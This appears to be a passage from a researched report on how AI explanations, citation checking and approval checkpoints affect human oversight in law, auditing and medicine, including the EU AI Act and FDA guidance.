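All 17 people whom Cheong and colleagues interviewed stressed that a human must verify AI output, and nine called current output unhelpful or unreliable for their work. Ten had never used AI professionally, so some of these views reflect expectation rather than experience. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (Stammbach, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites the same interviews for a stronger claim, that 85% of the defenders doubted AI could reliably verify research output. That percentage isn't possible with 17 people and may come from an earlier count, but the claim fits the tone of the interviews.

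Not every lawyer shares this doubt. Swoopes, Gu and Glassman (2025), in *Interface Design to Support Legal Reading and Writing*, interviewed 22 legal professionals. Many used AI for first drafts and verified the results by hand, but one saw AI as the only way to "double check your work with no bias". This view overstates how independent a model is, especially if the same model helped write the draft.

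Experienced defenders at the public defender's office in New Jersey put 100 questions to NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers from documents the user supplies, and 66% of the answers had problems. Some had false citations, some missed legal nuances, and others were incomplete or padded. Stammbach and colleagues then worked with the office to build a search engine that returns passages from its defenders' past briefs instead of generated answers. The search engine uses a language model only to summarise the case, so that the reader can decide whether to open the brief.

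The search engine also makes mistakes, and defenders judged about a third of the passages they assessed to be irrelevant. But a defender looking for the law on traffic stops can tell within seconds that a passage is about something else, while a false statement in a fluent answer may look exactly like a true one. The office based its choice more on whether its lawyers would notice a tool's errors than on how many errors it made.

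### Invented cases and misdescribed ones

A citation can fail in two main ways. The case may not exist, or it may not support the claim. An invented case is usually easy to expose, because a lawyer who searches for it in a legal database finds nothing, or finds a different case at that reference. She has to read and understand the judgment to expose a misdescribed case. One defender asked about the standard for ordering a mistrial because of conduct after the trial. The tool found a real case in which there had been a mistrial in the defendant's first trial, but the decision concerned a later trial.

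A working link can therefore reassure a lawyer without giving her the information she needs. Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026), in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, argue that citations alone don't give users enough access to the basis of an answer. Users must be able to check whether the source supports the specific claim, see why the system chose it, and challenge the answer if it is unsound. This is a philosophical argument about what justifies reliance, not a finding about how users behave, but the Missouri example illustrates it.

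Access also depends on money. A private lawyer who takes on public defence cases told Cheong and colleagues that Westlaw, one of the main commercial databases, was too expensive, and had only a free one from the state bar. The same citation can therefore be harder for some lawyers to check than for others.

Courts are seeing AI output that invents cases or misdescribes real ones. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, cites a public tracker of 2,203 court matters involving false AI output, 1,264 of them from 2026. In 933 of the matters, someone had cited a real authority for a point it does not support. The tracker covers only detected problems, and it can't be used to calculate an error rate because nobody knows how many filings used AI without trouble. Misdescribed cases are probably undercounted, since courts can overlook them more easily than invented ones.

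### How often legal answers go wrong

The best-known error rates for commercial legal tools are now dated. Demir reports that Magesh and colleagues found false or unsupported output on 17% to 33% of queries, although vendors had marketed some of the tools as free of hallucinations. The tools used retrieval-augmented generation, which means they looked up documents before writing an answer. GPT-4, a general model from 2023, did worse, at 43%. Qian and colleagues give the range for commercial products as 17% to 43%, which seems to include GPT-4 by mistake.

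Newer studies measure different things, so they can't show whether the commercial tools have improved on those rates:

| Study | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Citations to cases that don't exist or have the wrong name | About 25% for early GPT-3.5 models, 1.23% for the best GPT-4o release, 6.57% for GPT-5.1 |
| Afane and colleagues | Correct yes-or-no answers about state law | 58% for Westlaw AI, 64% for Lexis+ AI |
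| Demir | Choosing a wrong legal holding when the right one is missing | 38% to 86% for six general language models |

Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave eight generations of ChatGPT models the same 92 drafting tasks and checked more than 8,000 citations. They did not count a citation as an error if the case was real but failed to support the claim, so the true error rates were higher. At an error rate of 6.57%, a document with 20 citations would have about a 74% chance of containing at least one such error, if errors occurred independently. Newer models cited more cases per document, and more obscure ones, which take longer to check. The newest model tested dates from late 2025, so current models may do better or worse.

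Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, asked 1,647 questions about unemployment insurance in the American states. The commercial tools scored not far above the 50% that someone would have got by answering yes every time. The scores may be slightly unfair to them, because some of the official answers were wrong, and Afane and colleagues corrected these only when they rechecked STARA, a research tool that several of them had helped to develop. STARA's score then rose from 83% to 92%.

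Demir's test is the closest to the Missouri problem. Each question showed a passage from a court opinion and asked which of several holdings the cited case stood for. In 1,670 questions, Demir replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case and offered "none of these" as the correct answer. The language models often chose a wrong holding. They were mostly inexpensive models on low reasoning settings, so the most capable models might have been more cautious.

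The most careful system in the test, which gives probabilities instead of writing text, still chose a wrong holding in 30% of these questions. Its caution also led it to answer "none" in 26% of questions where the right holding was there. This caution is often worthwhile for a lawyer, because a wrong citation can reach a judge, while an unnecessary search wastes a few minutes.

AI can do part of the checking. When Liu and colleagues planted errors in extracts from legal briefs, a system built on GPT-5 found 84.4% of them. But judging by its combined score for finding errors and avoiding false alarms, only about four in ten of its warnings were right. In a smaller test, Qian and colleagues' auditing system caught 88% of the claims that two people with legal training judged poorly supported, and 80% of its warnings matched their judgement. A lawyer can use such systems to decide which citations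 to read first. But the systems miss some bad citations, so they would not satisfy the defenders who insist that a human verify the output.

### Claims that no citation can support

Some of the most important legal claims are that something is absent, such as that no case supports the other side, that a contract has no terms on patents, or that a state has no law on a subject. A passage that proves one rule exists can't prove that there is no rule anywhere else.

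Qian and colleagues give an example, though they don't draw this conclusion. Their system wrote that a marketing agreement did not address who owned the intellectual property, and cited a revenue-sharing clause. The audit correctly marked the claim as unsupported by that clause, but no other clause would have proved it either. To check the claim, a lawyer would have to read or search the whole agreement.

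The same difficulty affects the commercial tools that Afane and colleagues tested. Westlaw AI found 91% of the existing laws but also reported many that did not exist. Lexis+ AI missed 71% of the existing laws. A lawyer can check a law that Westlaw AI reports by opening the statute, but she has no statute to open when Lexis+ AI leaves a state off its list. Errors that a lawyer can't easily check are more dangerous, so comparing overall accuracy may make the wrong tool look safer.

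Public defenders face the problem on a larger scale when they review video. One wanted AI to find the moment when an officer reads a suspect his rights. A timestamp makes that answer easy to check, but it can't show that the rest of the footage contains nothing useful to the defence. Cheong and colleagues contrast the citations in a motion, which might take two hours to check, with 200 hours of video. Telling lawyers to verify everything doesn't help much with the video, because checking all of it would remove the reason for using AI.

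Several of the legal professionals in Swoopes and colleagues' study seem to have been thinking about omissions. The researchers showed them a reading tool that keeps every word of a document but fades the less important ones to grey. Some wanted to know how the tool decided what to fade. A summary would have removed those words, and a reader who didn't know they were missing couldn't have asked why.

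### When people have the source on the screen

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) reports that in earlier experiments, people who received AI answers with links clicked on them only 10% to 28% of the time. The paper's own experiment made checking easier by opening the evidence on the same screen. The researchers asked 208 crowdworkers to assess eight factual claims, with an AI's verdict and two evidence documents for each. Of the participants, 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three people opened none. In an early trial, participants had focused so much on the evidence that the researchers changed the question and added a time limit to make them pay attention to the AI.

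Explanations made participants less likely to check all the evidence. Among those who saw only the AI's verdict and its certainty, 83% opened all of it. The share fell to 57% when the AI also explained its verdict and 55% when it explained its uncertainty. Yet participants were not significantly more likely to accept wrong verdicts. They accepted 36% of them without an explanation, 39% with an explanation of the verdict and 32% with an explanation of the uncertainty. Some participants said comparing an explanation with the evidence helped them spot faults in the AI's logic.

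Participants also looked for signs of quality in the evidence itself. The researchers had hidden the sources' names, and some participants took statistics to mean that a source was respectable. Professionals would know more about the sources in their own field, but a passage full of figures could still impress them more than it should.

A study at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, had a less encouraging result for explanations. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) gave 162 American adults a table of facts that an AI had extracted from three articles on wildlife conservation. About 30% of the facts were wrong, because the researchers had replaced the right answers with plausible false ones. One group could open the full article, another saw the three passages most relevant to each answer, and the last saw an explanation by a language model. The final column below is a calculation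 from the published averages:

| What people could consult | Time per correct judgement | AI answers accepted | Judgements that were correct | Wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 seconds | 71.5% | 85.7% | About 74% |
| Three passages | 33.0 seconds | 64.7% | 83.1% | About 81% |
| Model's explanation | 25.4 seconds | 86.5% | 80.8% | About 40% |

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups because two effects largely cancelled out. People with explanations accepted almost every right answer but missed most of the wrong ones, so the similar accuracy doesn't show that explanations save time without drawbacks. If only one answer in 20 had been wrong and people had behaved the same way, the explanation group would have had the best overall score while still missing most of the errors. A lawyer who can lose a case through one false citation should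 care more about the last column than about the average.

People with explanations also had more trust in the AI that had extracted the facts, rating their trust at 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 for those with the full article. They did not trust the explanation itself any more than the other groups trusted the article or the passages.

The experiment's design put explanations at a disadvantage in one important way. Irons and colleagues instructed the model to justify each answer, including the false ones, although it sometimes explained why an answer was wrong instead. But participants had read that a different AI would assess whether the answer was correct and explain its assessment, so they had reason to treat the text as an independent check when it was closer to a one-sided argument. An explanation that gave the case for and against each answer might have done less harm. The model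 was also fairly small, and the participants were members of the public with nothing at stake.

Access to the sources probably explains much of the difference between the CSIRO study and the fact-checking experiment. Warren and colleagues gave people explanations in addition to the evidence, so anyone suspicious could open a document. In the CSIRO study, people with explanations couldn't see the article at all. A legal tool that puts its explanation beside the judgment is closer to the fact-checking experiment, at least for lawyers who open the judgment.

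Passages were a good compromise for simple facts, such as where a study took place. They seemed to work less well for lists and summaries, which draw on several parts of an article, although the difference from the full text was not statistically significant. A lawyer checking what a court decided may likewise need more than the paragraph a tool highlights, because the next page can contain an exception.

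### Confidence figures and logical arguments

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a milder version of the CSIRO pattern. Natural-language explanations raised people's acceptance of correct AI advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. When the advice was wrong, people overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Explanations therefore improved the study's overall measure of appropriate reliance, but that improvement doesn't show that they helped people tell good advice from bad.

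Showing the AI's confidence as a number might warn people about possible errors better than a written explanation does. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with puzzles in which people completed a visual pattern. People who saw the AI's predicted probabilities were the most accurate and recovered from its errors most often, while written explanations did not make people more accurate than the AI's answer alone. But no format did significantly better than the answer alone, so the advantage of showing probabilities may be due to chance.

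The result reversed when Cohen and colleagues used logic questions from the LSAT, the entrance test for American law schools. People who saw model-written explanations were more accurate and recovered from the AI's errors more often than people who saw probabilities or explanations by human experts.

The difference makes sense if explanations help mainly when people can check them. An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can compare each step of the explanation with the text and notice where the argument fails. A verbal description of a visual pattern is harder to follow and test. Some legal work can be checked the same way as an LSAT answer, such as deciding whether a clause on the screen lets a party end a contract early. But the defender with the question about temporary insanity in Missouri can't judge the answer without reading cases that the explanation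 only describes.

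## How do explanations and human oversight depend on each other?

Human oversight, a person's power and duty to check AI advice and override it, only works if that person has grounds for disagreeing. A public defender can reject an AI's answer about Missouri law, for example, but she has no good reason to until she reads the cases. Practitioners want the right to override, and explanations can give them grounds to use it. Suppose a recruitment tool shows that it rejected an applicant because of a two-year gap in his career. A recruiter who knows that he was caring for a sick parent can overrule the tool and say why.

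An explanation can also take the place of the overseer's own check. Suppose the tool gives "limited leadership experience" as its reason. The recruiter finds this plausible and doesn't open the CV, where she would have read that the applicant ran a team of 30. The firm will record that a human approved the rejection, although nobody checked it. The nurse managers who spent less of their viewing time on the schedule when they had reasons to read may have done something similar.

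### A hundred recommendations

An invented example shows how much the difference matters. Suppose an AI gives a professional 100 recommendations, 90 right and 10 wrong. Assume that rejecting a right recommendation always leads to a wrong decision and catching a wrong one always leads to a right decision.

| | Right recommendations rejected | Wrong recommendations caught | Correct decisions | Recommendations accepted |
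|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 0 | 0 | 90 | 100 |
| Professional, no explanations | 9 | 5 | 86 | 86 |
| Professional, persuasive explanations | 3 | 3 | 90 | 94 |
| Professional, checkable explanations | 3 | 8 | 95 | 89 |

Without explanations, the professional does worse than the AI alone because she rejects nine good recommendations while catching five bad ones. Persuasive explanations raise her score from 86 to 90, so a study that compared only these two conditions would report that explanations help. But her employer would also get 90 correct decisions by following the AI without any review, and she catches fewer errors than she did without explanations. Her oversight improves on the AI's results only when the explanations are checkable.

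Acceptance rates can't show which kind of explanation she has or how good her decisions are. Acceptance rises from 86 to 94 with persuasive explanations and from 86 to 89 with checkable ones. If she accepts 94 recommendations, she could make from 84 to 96 correct decisions, depending on how many of the six she rejects are wrong. If she accepts 89, the range is 79 to 99.

An experiment that used only correct advice, like the code-review study, couldn't distinguish the two kinds of explanation either, because the professional accepts 87 of the 90 correct recommendations with each kind.

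The totals also count all mistakes equally. Compared with no explanations, persuasive ones lead people to reject six fewer good recommendations but accept two more bad ones. They do more harm than good if accepting a bad recommendation is more than three times as harmful as rejecting a good one, which is plausible in medicine.

Oversight also becomes harder to justify as AI improves. If the professional kept the same habits but the AI were right 98 times in 100, she would make about 96 correct decisions even with checkable explanations, two fewer than the AI alone. Her oversight would still be worthwhile if the errors she caught were much worse than the ones she introduced. Otherwise, she would have to override the AI more selectively.

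### Checkpoints that one click can pass

Some systems require a person's approval before work can continue. In *Usable Is Not Enough*, Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026) tested one called CoSLR, which uses language models to help researchers write systematic literature reviews. The user must approve the search strategy, choose which papers to include and approve the final report. The user can pass each of these checkpoints with a single confirmation.

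After about 15 minutes with the tool, 63 people rated how much they trusted its summaries and reports "without additional human checking". Twenty-two rated their trust high, 22 were neutral and 19 rated it low. People who expected the tool to save more time tended to trust unchecked output more, although the correlation was modest (0.30).

As Islam and colleagues warn, these ratings don't show that anyone would skip a check. Someone who planned to check everything carefully at the three checkpoints could reasonably trust the result without *additional* checking. The researchers also didn't measure the output's accuracy, so they can't say whether 22 people trusted it too much. Most participants were students or researchers in software engineering, and none completed a full review.

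The design of the checkpoints is a clearer problem than the ratings, because a researcher can leave the same record of approvals whether she reads every paper or none. About 70% of participants wanted more opportunities to intervene manually, and some asked for clearer links between the generated text and the papers behind it. Without those links, a conscientious user at the final checkpoint has to search the papers herself to check whether a sentence is true, and more approval buttons would not help her much with that.

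### Where firms place human judgement

Professional firms often put people at the beginning and end of a task. Solon and McBurney describe research by King's College London, based on interviews with senior managers and partners at 11 professional service firms. Many interviewees described a "20-60-20 rule", in which people do the first and last 20% of a task and AI does the middle 60%. The first part includes framing the problem and writing the prompts, and the last part is assessing the output.

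This arrangement gives the overseer some grounds for disagreement. A tax adviser who has defined the client's problem can notice that a draft answers a different question. But she hasn't read the documents the AI read, so she may not notice that it overlooked an exception in them. To find that mistake, she needs either a reference she can follow or enough time to do part of the AI's work herself.

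The interviewees also have a commercial reason to emphasise human judgement. They said clients pay for insight and accountability, and that firms couldn't justify high fees for advice written mostly by AI. They may well be right about what clients want, but the interviews don't show how many errors the final 20% catches. Solon and McBurney's account is a short magazine article with few details of the method.

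In auditing, the equivalent of the middle 60% is often a first pass through many documents. Seethamraju and Hecimovic's main concern in *AI Use in Auditing* was how this affects auditors' judgement and skill. They interviewed 14 people, including seven audit partners and four auditors or audit managers. One partner described having AI test a section of the audit, such as operating expenses, and forward the results to an auditor for review.

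The firms limited AI mostly to narrow, repetitive tasks and generally did not make its use compulsory. They also avoided systems that were "like huge black boxes", which one manager said would be unacceptable to clients and would not comply with documentation standards. These firms would use a tool only if they had some visibility into its process. That visibility lets auditors document their work, but they could document a plausible error as thoroughly as a correct result.

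The interviewees knew about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions, and believed that careful deployment and training could control it. Seethamraju and Hecimovic acknowledge that this view may be optimistic. Most of their interviewees were senior people describing their own firms' precautions, and the study didn't test whether auditors noticed a tool's mistakes.

Automation bias can cause errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system didn't prompt them. The 100 recommendations include only errors of commission. Explanations do little about errors of omission, because they normally come with advice and in these cases the system gives none. When the San Diego model misses a case of sepsis, the nurse sees neither an alert nor any reasons, so she needs to keep looking for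 sepsis herself.

### The skill to question an explanation

An explanation that can be checked is useful only to someone with the skill to check it. An experienced auditor may see at once from the explanation that a tool has treated a machine repair as the purchase of a new machine. A trainee who has never sorted such expenses by hand might read the same explanation and miss the error.

Automation can remove the practice through which people learn to do this. One partner told Seethamraju and Hecimovic that firms would like to give manual jobs to AI, but that auditors need experience of those jobs, and would also lose experience if AI took over tasks that involve a lot of judgement. The same partner didn't expect the loss of mundane skills to matter much, because those skills may become obsolete and new auditors are learning many technical ones. But the loss may matter more than the partner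 expected, because earlier research that Seethamraju and Hecimovic cite suggests that mundane work also teaches people how to make sense of what they find.

The same problem could affect the 20-60-20 rule. Today's partners can judge the 60% that AI does partly because they spent years doing that work as juniors. Solon and McBurney report that partners' use of AI for junior tasks is narrowing entry into the profession and may leave fewer chances to learn from experience. If so, firms could keep the final human check but gradually lose the people who can do it well.

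Tools can also make novices feel more competent than they are. In a 2014 study by Dowling and Leech, which Seethamraju and Hecimovic describe, new auditors who used a restrictive audit support system felt they were better auditors because they could complete tasks easily. In a 2011 study by Seow, novices who had to explore on their own found more weaknesses in a company's controls than those who relied on the system. Both studies predate today's AI, but they concern the skill an overseer needs.

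Seethamraju and Hecimovic cite 2023 research by Arnold and others, which found that systems can limit users' loss of skill by showing explanations automatically and matching them to the user's level of knowledge. Good explanations can therefore help people become better overseers, though people already need some skill to recognise a bad explanation.

### What safeguards achieve and what they cost

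A tool can protect the overseer's judgement by asking for it before showing the AI's advice. This is a form of cognitive forcing, a design that makes people think before they can accept a suggestion. Islam and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca and others (2021) in which cognitive forcing reduced overreliance, but people rated it less favourably than easier interfaces. A firm that chooses tools by user satisfaction may therefore reject the more protective design.

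In the earlier example, a doctor and an AI disagree in 26 of 100 cases. If the doctor decided before seeing the AI's advice, they would see a disagreement in eight of the ten cases the AI gets wrong. They still wouldn't notice the other two errors, because the doctor is wrong in those cases too.

However, she has to diagnose all 100 patients herself, so the AI saves her little time. Deciding before seeing the advice also doesn't stop it from influencing people. Physicians in the intensive care simulation often changed their doses after seeing the AI's suggestions. But their first answer leaves a record of what the advice changed, which an ordinary approval does not.

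Another safeguard is to require professionals to write down their reason for accepting advice. This could help if the reason had to mention something outside the AI's explanation, such as a passage in the original contract. Otherwise, they can copy the AI's reason or ask a language model to write one. Written reasons may also fail to show what influenced a decision. This seems to have happened in the code-review experiment, where very few of them mentioned the AI.

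In practice, many organisations may require reasons for rejecting AI advice but not for accepting it. At the audit firms, managers who didn't use an AI tool had to explain why, although the firms treated their answers as feedback for improving the tool. Busy people have a reason to accept advice if they can do so with a click but must write a paragraph to reject it. Requiring a reason for both would remove this imbalance but add work to every decision, including the many that are obviously right. A firm could limit the requirement to decisions where a mistake would be serious.

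Sampling takes less work than checking everything twice. A second professional takes a random sample of the accepted recommendations and works out the answers without seeing the AI's advice. In the 100-case example, 7 of the 94 recommendations accepted with persuasive explanations are wrong, compared with 2 of the 89 accepted with checkable ones. A sample of 20 would contain one or two errors in the first case and usually none or one in the second, too few to distinguish the two cases reliably. A sample of 200 from a longer period would contain about 15 errors in the first case and about 4 in the second, a difference large enough to notice easily.

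Sampling therefore corrects few errors directly, but it can show a firm whether its oversight works. The firm would also have to sample rejected recommendations to find out how much good advice its staff turn down. Sampling works best when a second expert can establish the right answer. It works less well for loan decisions, because the bank may have to wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and it never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

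All of these safeguards need time to work. If checking takes three minutes per recommendation, the professional with checkable explanations spends five hours on 100 recommendations and catches eight errors, about one every 37 minutes. If the AI improves until only one recommendation in 100 is wrong, she will spend more than six hours for each error she catches. Managers will probably want to cut checking time long before the AI is that accurate, and for minor decisions they may be right. Islam and colleagues suggest saving the more demanding checks, such as opening a cited source or confirming a particular claim, for the stages where an unnoticed error would do the most harm.

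However, time doesn't guarantee a good check. In the fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues, most participants opened both evidence documents for every claim, yet people accepted roughly a third of the AI's wrong verdicts. A log of which sources a reviewer opened is better evidence of oversight than a click on "approve", but it can't show that the reviewer understood them.

Finally, professionals need protection when they override AI advice. The Jordanian nurse who said that nurses carry risk without authority might see a clear mistake and still not challenge it. A professional who rejects good advice also stands out more than one who accepts bad advice along with everyone else. An employer could promise to judge overrides by what the person knew at the time instead of by the outcome. This would cost little, but it could encourage bad overrides as well as good ones. Without explanations,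 the professional in the example already rejects nine right recommendations to catch five wrong ones, and more freedom to override wouldn't make her better at choosing which ones to reject.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to support both explanation and oversight. Under Article 13, these systems must be transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe the system's accuracy and known risks and, where applicable, include information that helps explain its output. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or override the advice.

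Neither article requires a particular kind of explanation, such as a feature attribution, for every output. Article 14 also doesn't set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. A developer could probably argue that an override button, good instructions and a warning about automation bias are enough, although a regulator might reply that oversight that misses most errors isn't effective.

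These requirements do not apply yet. In July 2026, the European Union amended the Act and postponed them:

| Provision | Systems it covers | Date of application |
|---|---|---|
| Articles 13 and 14 | High-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 13 and 14 | High-risk AI in products covered by the laws in Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
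| Article 86 | High-risk uses listed in Annex III, except critical infrastructure | 2 August 2026, but with the difficulty described below |

The delay came partly because the technical standards weren't ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists one standard for high-risk systems as published, on quality management, and the rest as still in development. Developers therefore have little official detail about what counts as effective oversight.

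The requirements may take longer to apply to some systems. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules take effect has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The European Commission can also limit Articles 13 and 14 for products that other EU laws already regulate at least as strictly. A hospital could therefore use a sepsis alert for years before Article 14 applies to it, if it ever does.

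The amended Article 4 already requires employers to support their staff's understanding of AI through measures suited to people's knowledge and to how they use the system. Employers need not guarantee any specific level of understanding. Such training could teach recruiters about automation bias, though knowing about a bias doesn't necessarily enable someone to avoid it.

Article 86 gives a person affected by a decision, such as a rejected job applicant, the right to ask the organisation that made it for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. According to the text in Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)*, the decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation doesn't have to explain how the model calculated its score.

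This right could still expose nominal oversight. If a recruiter approved every rejection without opening a CV, an honest account of the AI's role would have to show that the AI in effect made the decisions. An employer that expects requests for explanations therefore has an incentive to make sure its recruiters can give their own reasons.

It is unclear when people can start using the right to an explanation. Article 86 isn't in the postponed part of the Act, so the general date of 2 August 2026 seems to apply. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk under Annex III don't apply until December 2027. If a rejected applicant asks for an explanation before then, the employer may dispute whether the right has taken effect.

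### What the US Food and Drug Administration asks

In the United States, a clinician's ability to check a recommendation helps determine whether the software that made it is legally a medical device. A 2016 law excludes decision support software from the definition of a device if it meets four criteria. The Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (January 2026) explains how the agency interprets them. The fourth criterion requires that the software let health professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software when making decisions about individual patients.

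The FDA recommends that developers provide several kinds of information in plain language:

- the software's purpose, and the users and patients it is for
- the data it needs, and the quality that data must have
- how it produces recommendations, what data its developers relied on and how it performed in clinical studies
- relevant facts about the patient, including missing or unexpected values

The list covers the system as a whole and the individual case, and practitioners ask for information about both. The FDA also warns against information overload and suggests showing the most relevant information first. Its recommendations aren't binding, so a developer can use another approach that allows independent review.

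An explanation is not enough if the clinician has no time to use it. The FDA doesn't consider software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to meet the fourth criterion, because clinicians are unlikely to have time for an independent review. It also argues that automation bias increases when people must act urgently. An alert that predicts sepsis four hours ahead would presumably fail the criterion, however clear its reasons. The cutoff is less obvious for slower decisions, and the law firm Covington's commentary *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support CDS software guidance* (2026) notes that the agency left open when a decision counts as time-critical.

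Software that fails the criterion is still legal, but the FDA can regulate it as a device. In effect, US law lets the clinician's review replace some of the regulator's. This is close to the principle that a professional needs either the reasons for advice or good evidence that the system works. The weakness is that the criterion concerns what the software is intended to let clinicians do. A tool could presumably qualify even if most clinicians accepted its recommendations without reading the basis for them, although the FDA says developers may sometimes need to test usability.

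The FDA is also considering how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI. Its discussion paper proposes judging risk by how independently a device acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be, according to *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), a response from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. A tool that drafts an order for a doctor to approve would count as less independent than one that places the order itself, but that assumption is only safe if the doctor actually reviews the draft.

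*Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that health provider groups are lobbying the FDA to make technology companies responsible for these devices' safety and performance, arguing that the companies are best equipped to evaluate them. This argument is strong for faults that no clinician could detect, such as a model that performs badly for one group of patients, but weaker when the AI recommends penicillin and the doctor's screen shows the patient's allergy.
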